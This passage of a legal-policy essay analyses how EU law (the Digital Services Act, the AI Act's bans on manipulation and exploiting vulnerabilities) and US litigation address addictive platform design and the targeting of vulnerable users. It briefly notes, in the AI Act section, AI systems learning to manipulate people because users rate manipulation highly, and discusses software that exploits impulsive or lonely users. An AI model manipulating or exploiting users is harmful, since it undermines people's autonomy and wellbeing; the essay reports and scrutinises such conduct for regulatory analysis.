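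In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly under Article 25, because the blue checkmarks on paying users' accounts could mislead people about who had been verified. X objected that the finding interfered with its freedom to conduct a business. The Commission answered that a proportionate limit on that freedom is lawful (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*). The Article 25 finding, however, concerned a misleading symbol that every user saw.

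Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special-category data, even with the user's explicit consent, which can make such profiling lawful under the GDPR. If the CJEU's broad reading of that category also applies here, advertisers may not target people whom a platform has inferred to be depressed, but they can probably still target people inferred to be impulsive. The ban doesn't cover the posts and videos that a platform recommends, which are most of what people see.

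Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system without profiling. Users can therefore avoid recommendations based on inferences about them, if the option is easy to find and stays on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that choice permanent for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. Even a permanent option may do little for people who cannot stop scrolling, since they would have to choose a duller feed.

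Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for those minors. It also bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission recommended switching off autoplay, streaks and push notifications for children by default, and basing recommendations more on what children say they want to see than on how they behave. The Commission has published no equivalent guidelines for adults.

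### What the largest platforms must do

Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the "systemic risks" of their service every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems, advertising and use of data contribute to them. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the Act neither prohibits nor defines addictive design. However, one of the Act's explanatory recitals mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions".

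Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. A reminder to take a break may be reasonable and proportionate, but it is not effective if nearly everyone dismisses it.

Under Article 37, the platform pays an independent firm to audit its compliance each year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond. The platform must later publish its risk assessment and the audit, though it can remove confidential information.

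Article 40 lets regulators demand a company's data and an explanation of how its algorithms work and were tested. Vetted researchers can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data.

The invented shopping app would escape most of this. It is not an online platform if it sells only its own stock. Even if it hosts other sellers and so counts as a platform, the exclusion in Article 25 may leave the late-night offers to consumer law, and a million users is far too few for Articles 34 and 35 to apply. With 45 million users, the company would have to assess how its countdown affects compulsive buyers and take effective steps to reduce any harm. The nearest real case involves Shein, an online fashion marketplace.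 Isola reports that the Commission opened proceedings against it in February 2026 over features such as points that reward users for activity.

### What the companies assessed

Meta's risk assessments of Instagram and Facebook for 2023 to 2025 do not treat addictive design as a separate risk. Meta says that health effects are relevant to every problem area and already count towards its severity scores. Isola found no dedicated analysis of features that prolong use, and no specific measures against compulsive use. Spreading a risk across other categories is not necessarily wrong, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone examined endless scrolling.

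TikTok has gone further, at least in its risk reports. Its 2023 report had no category for excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission began investigating the company, TikTok added a category for online well-being, which it renamed "online engagement" in 2025. In the 2025 report, it rated the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that little evidence supports the second rating. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that tries to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row when each is harmless alone but they may be harmful together. As evidence, TikTok counted the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on subjects such as suicide. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so counting removals doesn't measure whether it works.

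Google was more direct about YouTube. EDRi notes that its assessment explicitly mentions that YouTube's features and design may stimulate behavioural addiction.

The audits have added little on this point. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round of assessments and audits covered design too little and were vague about data, metrics and methods. In a later round, the accounting firm KPMG found that rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. Auditors can more easily check whether a platform has a complaints system and answers complaints on time than whether its feed increases loneliness among users who are already lonely.

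The companies had better information than they published. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the 2025 assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. Many of the tools that the companies had presented as safeguards were used by fewer than 2% of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional prompt to take a break. TikTok's leadership had initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%.

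Documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, which became public in October 2024 because of faulty redactions, show that teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before TikTok tested a time-limit tool and about 107 with it. The 5% limit would have allowed a drop of about five minutes, more than three times the actual drop. A regulator who knew only that TikTok offered minors a default limit of 60 minutes might have expected a much larger effect.

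### TikTok Lite and the findings of February 2026

The first addictive-design case that the Commission closed under the DSA lasted less than four months. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment before the launch. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards scheme, which TikTok did itself two days later. In August the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not to launch a similar one.

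TikTok had launched a risky feature without first assessing it, so the Commission did not need to show that the points had made anyone an addict. TikTok could give up the scheme easily because it was a small addition to the business. The main TikTok app is central to the business, and the proceedings the Commission opened on it in February 2024 are still running.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), which listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission believes that a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts users on "autopilot". It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In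 its view, TikTok's time limits were easy to dismiss, and its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

The Commission drew its evidence from TikTok's assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with specialists, including experts in behavioural addiction. An EU official told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that several of the assessments had serious shortcomings. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and promised to challenge them by every available means.

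### Rabbit holes

In July 2026, the Commission published its second set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, on the privacy of children's accounts, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026). The third set, published on 6 November, is the most relevant to inferred vulnerability. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's "For You" feed responds to a user's interest in sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more of the same. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the potential harm as greatest for vulnerable adults and minors.

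A simplified feed shows how this can happen without any label for sadness. Suppose 2% of the videos are sad, and the feed gives each subject a share of the next session in proportion to the time the user spent on it in the last one. Someone who watches sad videos for as long as any others will keep seeing 2%. After ten sessions, someone who lingers on them for 10% longer will see about 5%, and someone who lingers for 50% longer will see about 54%. TikTok's real system is far more complicated, but any system that shows users more of what they linger on will tend to turn small differences in viewing time into large differences in what they see.

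Recommendation software cannot tell from watch time alone whether a person enjoys a video or keeps watching while it makes them miserable. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of implicit signals such as viewing time. The KIDS Act, a proposed EU law, would prohibit platforms from using engagement signals alone to choose what children see.

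Amnesty International had already tested TikTok's feed with accounts posing as children. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes the two studies, which found that the feed could draw children interested in mental health into depressive and suicidal content. In the first, published in 2023, almost half the videos shown after five or six hours were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share shown to accounts with no such interest. A new account has no viewing history for the feed to personalise from, so the researchers built one up. But they decided in advance what their accounts would watch, so the tests do not show how a real teenager would behave.

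The Commission's investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the case would not be about removing content. According to the Commission, dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Officials told reporters that they had enough evidence without access to the exact algorithm, but kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not adapt to them. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, but nobody else can judge its strength until a final decision is published.

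A ban on deceptive interfaces could hardly cover any of this, because each video is lawful, the user chose to keep watching, and nobody lied. Articles 34 and 35 apply because the repetition may be harmful, so the Commission can examine the effect of watching a thousand videos without identifying a single decision that TikTok distorted.

### Meta, and the objection that the law is too vague

The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024. It issued preliminary findings in April 2026 on how Meta keeps out children under 13, and on 10 July on addictive design. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four features as in TikTok's case. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive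 use, and that teenagers could easily dismiss the default time limits. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system less oriented towards engagement.

The Commission is still separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, including designs that "may exploit minors' vulnerabilities and inexperience". Its findings on addictive design remain preliminary for both Meta and TikTok. Each company can reply in writing, and the Commission can then make a final decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

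Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the findings may not survive in court. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what it required. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines on mitigating this kind of risk. On this view, the findings mainly serve to pressure Meta and TikTok to offer changes. In X's case, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, which suggests that decisions on Meta and TikTok will come in 2027 or later, followed by years of appeals.

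The objection is stronger against some parts of the findings than others. A company could reasonably say it did not know the law required autoplay to be off by default, but it would struggle to say the same about omitting its own data on children's night-time use, because Article 34 names minors, mental well-being and recommender systems, and the recital mentions addiction. The Commission therefore has a stronger case on the missing assessment than on any particular redesign, and a stronger case for children, who are covered by guidelines, than for vulnerable adults. The Digital Fairness Act would avoid some of the difficulty by requiring an off switch for features like autoplay.

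### The American trials

In the American cases, juries decide whether a company harmed a particular person. A federal court in California has consolidated claims by families, school districts and more than 40 state attorneys general against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. California's state courts have a similar group of cases, and the first to reach a verdict was tried in Los Angeles in early 2026.

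The claimant, identified as Kaley or KGM, was a 20-year-old woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

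A "substantial factor" does not have to be the only cause. American courts also generally make a negligent defendant pay for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, so a claimant like Kaley does not have to show that anyone knew or had inferred her fragility. But each claimant has to prove what caused their own illness, and a verdict about one young woman is weak evidence of how often the same features harm others. The verdict matters because it may influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

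In the same week, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The state's case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms and what the company had said about safety, though it also alleged addictive design. One provision of the law forbids taking advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity to a grossly unfair degree. This is close to a ban on exploitation, but Meta could know that some of its users were children without a psychological model of them.

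TikTok has settled a claim by Alabama. EU officials told Martin that the settlement covers the recommender system in less depth than their November findings do.

The claimants drew much of their material from internal documents. In a November 2025 filing, school districts quoted a Meta researcher who had written to colleagues that Instagram "is a drug" and "we're basically pushers". They also described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and says that the study's method was flawed and that the quotations are taken out of context. A joke between colleagues is weak evidence of how a feature affects people. The study is more direct evidence, though participants who know they have given something up may report feeling better because they expect to.

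### Design, publishing or speech

The companies have two main legal defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment protects their own speech, which they say includes choosing and arranging posts. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay.

Design is hard to separate from content, because endless scrolling holds people's attention only if the content interests them. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the federal litigation, ruled feature by feature. She held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds and the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement, but not over poor parental controls or the lack of tools for limiting one's own use. The ruling therefore gave the part of the service that adapts to each person more protection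 than its user controls. Claimants could still argue that the companies should have warned users about the risks.

The two defences also conflict. If a feed is the company's own expression, the company is less obviously a mere publisher of other people's posts. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this reasoning in a case about a child who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it.

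In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also in 2024, the US Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's content standards as protected expression. It expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. A company has a fairly good claim to be speaking when it ranks posts by its own idea of what is worthwhile, but a weaker one when its software shows people whatever they are least able to look away from. In 2025 another federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, partly because whether a feed is protected expression depends on how its algorithm works.

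### Whether a platform modelled anyone's susceptibility

None of the Commission's published findings depends on a platform having estimated a particular user's susceptibility, and the Los Angeles jury did not have to find that Meta or YouTube had done so. The November findings come closest because they concern a feed that adapts to each person's behaviour, but the alleged breach is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the resulting risk. The Commission can therefore examine what vulnerable users receive without proving that the software identified them as vulnerable, which helps when a system stores no susceptibility score.

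The American documents show that the companies could identify heavy use in some detail. According to Chapman and Steinberg, internal studies suggest that Meta and TikTok each classed millions of American minors as showing "problematic use" or "objectively harmful usage". These labels describe how people were already using the app and don't predict who would be susceptible to heavy use. There is no public evidence that either company used the labels to hold those users' attention for longer, and the companies could equally have used them to decide whose notifications to silence at night.

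An internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, showed that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation from TikTok in August 2026.

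This control group is close to the experiment that university researchers could not get permission to run. If TikTok assigned users to it at random, comparing them with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition and whether the effect was largest for people who had lingered on sad videos. The Commission can demand records of the test under Article 40. It has said it obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, but not whether they include the results.

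## From 2021: The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Most of the Act ranks AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices altogether. Point (a) prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques, and point (b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

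Point (b) deals with exploitation more directly than anything in the Digital Services Act. But it protects people only if their vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and many people are easy to exploit for other reasons.

### From the proposal to the final text

The 2021 proposal was narrower. Its ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, which influence people below the threshold of awareness. Its ban on exploitation protected only groups who were vulnerable because of their age or a physical or mental disability. Both bans applied only to systems that caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The system also had to use the technique or exploit the vulnerability "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, which implied that intent was required. A company whose software had learned by itself to exploit people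 could have argued that nobody intended the distortion.

Legislators replaced "in order to" with "with the objective, or the effect", so an authority can now act on what a system does to people without proving intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces several other changes to European Parliament amendments, including the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones. The final text also protects people in a specific social or economic situation, and the victim can be one person instead of a group. It broadened the bans by counting financial harm, which matters in any case about selling, but narrowed them by requiring harm to be "significant", a word that the 2021 version did not contain.

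In June 2023 Parliament voted for a broader version of point (b) that included people's "known or predicted personality traits". That version would have covered a score for impulsivity, which is a predicted personality trait. The phrase was dropped in negotiations with national governments that ended in December 2023. These were private, so it is hard to tell whether the negotiators rejected the idea or only the wording. A company accused of exploiting impulsive customers would cite the deletion in its defence.

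Similar wording remains in the Act's ban on social scoring. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". It applies if the score leads to detrimental treatment that occurs in an unrelated context, or that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. It does not require significant harm. An authority could therefore try to apply this ban to a seller who scores customers' self-control, but it would have to explain why getting the same discount at a worse moment is detrimental. Because point (c) mentions personality, it is also harder to argue that legislators left it out of point (b) by accident.

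### What an authority has to prove

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break each ban into conditions, and an authority has to prove all of them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act definitively.

The ban applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model trained on purchase records qualifies. A rule that a manager writes by hand, such as sending a voucher to everyone who has not ordered for 30 days, almost certainly does not, even if it generates as many sales. The ban also requires that a company place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up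 copy of the Act, shows that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the ban covers a shop that builds an AI system only for itself. Testing before release is exempt, but testing in real-world conditions, such as an experiment on a company's customers, is not.

Under point (b), the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission reads "vulnerability" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility, but reads the three causes more strictly. Age covers children under 18 and older people whose mental capacity has declined or who struggle with technology. One example is a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives out unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that,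 together with other barriers, hinders a person from taking a full part in society. A specific social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty.

Sellers seldom record any of this, but they can use other data as a substitute. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes. It would not apply point (b) to a company that targets people by their phone model, the size of their city or how much they travel, because these reflect income only in a general way. Much commercial data indicates income less closely than a postcode but more closely than a phone model.

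The ban is harder to apply to systems that no one designed to find weaknesses. The European Commission says that a system that affects disadvantaged people most because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, since it does not target them. The Commission does consider it exploitation if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does nothing about it. This knowledge requirement fits poorly with the Act's words "or the effect", which apply regardless of what the company knows, and it gives companies a reason not to check their systems for these problems.

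The exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, a test borrowed from consumer law. An authority can usually judge this by the average member of the targeted group. The Commission accepts that this may not work for highly personalised manipulation, in which case it would let the authority examine the effect on a particular person. This avoids a problem with the 2005 consumer directive, under which the reactions of the wrongly flagged majority could hide the effect on the few people at risk. Unlike point (a), point (b) doesn't require the authority to show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that the protected groups are already less able to defend themselves.

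Finally, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm. To judge whether harm is significant, the European Commission would consider how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects accumulate. The Commission would also ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

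The effect on each individual must also be significant, which makes this test stricter than the American one for mass-market selling. Suppose a system gets 100,000 customers to waste €20 each. The FTC could treat the combined €2 million loss as a substantial injury, but under Article 5 a single loss of €20 would rarely be enough, however many people suffered it. Losing €20 every week would be more serious, especially for someone living on benefits.

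### Impulsivity, ADHD, gambling disorder and debt

Point (b) does not protect an impulsive adult who has no disability or financial difficulty. Impulsivity is not on the list, and the word "any" before "vulnerabilities" does not add it, because the vulnerability must still result from a listed cause. The European Commission takes the same view of loneliness, which it regards as something anyone may experience.

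Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often makes people impulsive. An adult with ADHD could well qualify as disabled, because the condition is long-term and can seriously hinder work and daily life. The definition of disability does not mention a diagnosis, but an authority would want evidence of the impairment and its link to the person's susceptibility. Two people could therefore receive the same offer because they are impulsive, with the same result, but only the one with ADHD would be protected.

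The company might reply that it targeted impulsivity and knew nothing about anyone's disability. Suppose that 3% of its customers have ADHD, and that its model flags 20% of them and 6% of everyone else. About 9% of the flagged customers would then have ADHD, three times the share among all customers. That link may or may not be close enough to resemble the postcode example. An authority could avoid that argument by relying on the effect on customers with ADHD, but it would first have to identify them.

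Gambling disorder is a harder case. It is a recognised illness, but not every illness is a disability. In a 2013 employment case about two Danish workers with lasting pain, the CJEU held that an illness can amount to a disability if it limits a person's participation in working life for a long time. The AI Act's definition comes from a different directive, but both the definition and the ruling follow the United Nations convention on disability. Someone whose gambling has kept them out of work for years would have a good argument that they are disabled, though the argument would be weaker for a milder or more recent disorder. American disability law expressly excludes compulsive gambling.

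A person in serious debt has a clearer claim to protection. The European Commission says that temporary circumstances, including over-indebtedness, may count as a specific economic situation. An ordinary mortgage presumably would not. If a lender used AI to find people who could not pay their debts and sold them expensive loans, an authority could probably establish every element of the ban. A bank may still use the same information to protect struggling customers or offer them better terms. The ban could also protect a compulsive gambler whose disorder does not qualify as a disability, if their debts put them in a specific economic situation.

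Under point (b), an impulsive person who is solvent may therefore gain protection only after targeted offers have pushed them far enough into debt to join a protected group.

### Whether the ban on manipulation fills the gap

Point (a) protects everyone, whatever the cause of their weakness. The European Commission suggests that point (a) may cover exploiting loneliness, or other weaknesses outside point (b), if the company or its system uses a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The Act does not define that phrase, but the Commission takes it to mean a technique designed or objectively aiming to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. One of its examples is an AI system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them.

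On this reading, "purposefully" does not require a human purpose. A system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because users rate manipulation highly, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The company can still avoid the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. This interpretation makes sense for systems that learn, but a court might prefer the word's ordinary meaning. The Commission itself says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

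Point (a) does not prohibit lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's ability to decide. The Commission's example of persuasion is a company that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to support them better. Secretly inferring their emotions to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy would be manipulation. Subliminal techniques can be acceptable if, for instance, a language learner has freely agreed to them. Advertising that uses AI to match people's preferences is not manipulative in itself.

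Openness is a doubtful test for separating persuasion from manipulation. A recital in the Act states that people may notice a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it, which is consistent with the 2025 finding on warnings about targeted political adverts. Few advertisers explain how their systems work, so much ordinary marketing also falls outside the Commission's description of persuasion. Whether such marketing is illegal under Article 5 will often depend on whether it causes significant harm.

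In the invented shopping app, an authority would argue that the company secretly chose the moment when impulsive users were least able to resist, much like the company in the example about hidden emotions. The Commission also thinks people can make an informed decision only if they know how an AI system may affect their behaviour, and the app's users do not know that a score determines when their offer arrives. The company would answer that the discount is genuine and the clock is visible, and might add that its AI only produces a number while an ordinary program sends the messages. This last argument should fail because the score exists to choose the messages. The authority would still need to prove significant harm, probably by finding compulsive buyers whose repeated purchases had led to serious debt or distress.

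Point (a) therefore fills part of the gap. It could protect an impulsive adult from ruin, but probably not from a year of purchases that they regret and can just about afford. A consumer authority could act on those purchases under the 2005 directive, which does not require significant harm. Breaches of other laws may also help to prove manipulation, because the European Commission considers it a sign of manipulation when a company gets round data protection rules to influence people. Conversely, the Future of Privacy Forum says that a company can use its compliance with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act to help show that it has respected Article 5.

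### Emotions in a voice and in a message

The AI Act's separate rules for emotion recognition do not cover most online systems that detect distress or loneliness, because the Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, this one does not require that the data can identify a person uniquely, so it can include data from someone's voice, facial expressions, heartbeat or typing rhythm.

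The text a person types is not biometric data. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot late at night that she cannot sleep and has nobody to talk to. Software that infers her sadness from the pauses between her keystrokes is an emotion recognition system, but software that infers it from her words is not, even though the words are much better evidence. A record of which products she opened and when is not biometric either. Very detailed data on how she moved the mouse might be, but a company can usually do without it.

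Some biometric systems fall outside the definition as well. The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, but the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that detected exhaustion in a customer's voice would not count as recognising an emotion, even though exhausted people may be easier to sell to. Impulsivity is a trait, so a system that inferred it from someone's face would probably not meet the definition either.

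Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The text does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads the ban as limited to systems that use it, for consistency with the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. The exceptions are narrow, so an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. The ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. This distinction reflects legislators' concern about the power that employers and schools have over people.

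Outside work and education, emotion recognition is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk duties apply, providers will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Companies that use such a system must already tell the people exposed to it. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

In a recital, legislators justified their concern about emotion recognition partly by its weak scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. This is a good reason to distrust a system that reads faces, but it does not explain why inferring emotions from text should be exempt from the same duties. Inaccurate inferences from text raise the same worry, and accurate ones are more useful to anyone who wants to exploit the person. Some reformers would therefore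 regulate inferences about emotion whatever data they come from.

### The Commission's first review

The European Commission must consider every year whether Article 5 needs changing. It published its first findings in May 2026 in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. The Commission would support a new ban only if a harmful practice fell outside Article 5 and other EU laws left a gap. Most of the national governments that took part saw no need for changes, mainly because nobody had yet enforced the existing bans. Of the 547 businesses, organisations and individuals who answered a public consultation, just over 10% proposed additions.

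Several respondents asked about AI systems that enable dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission thought points (a) and (b) already covered the most harmful cases, and that the 2005 directive and the Digital Services Act might deal with others. It reached a similar view on companion chatbots and chatbots that offer mental health support. It also saw no immediate need to extend the ban on emotion recognition, because it lacked evidence that the duties on high-risk systems would be insufficient. It promised to keep monitoring all of these, as well as AI used in debt collection, where it specifically mentioned vulnerable consumers.

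The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It selected about 30% for closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those were relevant to Article 5. The database draws mostly on news reports, and the Commission acknowledged that its entries were often brief and unverified. Covert exploitation is also harder to report than a faked video of a politician, because someone who receives an offer at their weakest moment seldom knows that there is anything to report. A shortage of reported cases is therefore poor evidence that companies are not exploiting people.

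The one gap the review found is that points (a) and (b) do not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. That reading is sensible, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines had suggested otherwise by listing the generation of child abuse material among the examples of serious harm to children under point (b). If the Commission's view of such a grave case could shift within about 15 months, companies and authorities should be cautious about relying on its less obvious examples, including those on loneliness and personalised messages.

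### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The European Parliament and Council closed that gap in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the proposed Digital Omnibus on data protection. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The amendments did not change the wording of points (a) and (b). They also postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

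The new bans are easier to enforce than the old ones because the authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour was distorted or that significant harm followed. A provider breaks them if its system is meant to produce the forbidden material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule for systems that foreseeably learn to exploit compulsive customers, but it would be harder to apply. Inspectors can judge an image by looking at it, but they would need to know who received a message, since the same message may be harmless to one customer and ruinous to another.

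Another amendment could help companies find out whether their systems exploit people. In exceptional cases, providers and users of AI systems may now process special-category data to detect and correct biases that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A betting company might use health data to check whether its model treats people with gambling disorder worse than others, if no other data would do. But it doesn't have to run that check. It also must not give other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor would apparently find it difficult to repeat the analysis.

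The rules for enforcing Article 5 have applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the type of body that also checks product safety. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, so they have to seek it under other laws.

The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, exclusive power over AI systems built into the largest platforms. With some exceptions, the office also supervises AI systems when the same company develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, which would include many leading chatbots. For the platforms, the Commission is to start from the risk assessments and audits they already produce under the Digital Services Act.

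A recital lets the Commission use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. In its TikTok case, the Commission has collected internal documents and data about a feed that adapts to people's sadness. These would be useful evidence for a case under Article 5, but unless TikTok consents, the Commission would apparently have to obtain them again under the AI Act.

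Decisions on points (a) and (b) are likely to take a long time. In May 2026 the European Commission reported that countries were still designating their authorities. The case over X's checkmarks took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, and an authority enforcing Article 5 will usually have much more to prove.

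## From 2023: Rules for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot's user may tell it that they are lonely, why, and when it feels worst, whereas a shop has to guess at a customer's loneliness from purchase records. The company can store that message, and the chatbot can refer to it weeks later. The system that receives information about a user's weakness also writes the reply, while in most online advertising several companies divide the work of collecting data, choosing an audience and writing the advert.

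Most rules for companion chatbots so far protect minors or people at risk of suicide. They offer much less protection to lonely adults with money to spend.

### Replika and emotionally fragile users

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets people create a virtual friend, partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, and Luka blocked access there. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cited press tests that found risks to minors and to "emotionally vulnerable individuals". Luka promoted the app as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and find love. The Garante thought these features could increase the danger to vulnerable people because they affect mood.

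The legal grounds were more conventional. Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block people who said they were underage. Its privacy policy was so vague that the Garante could not tell which legal basis Luka relied on.

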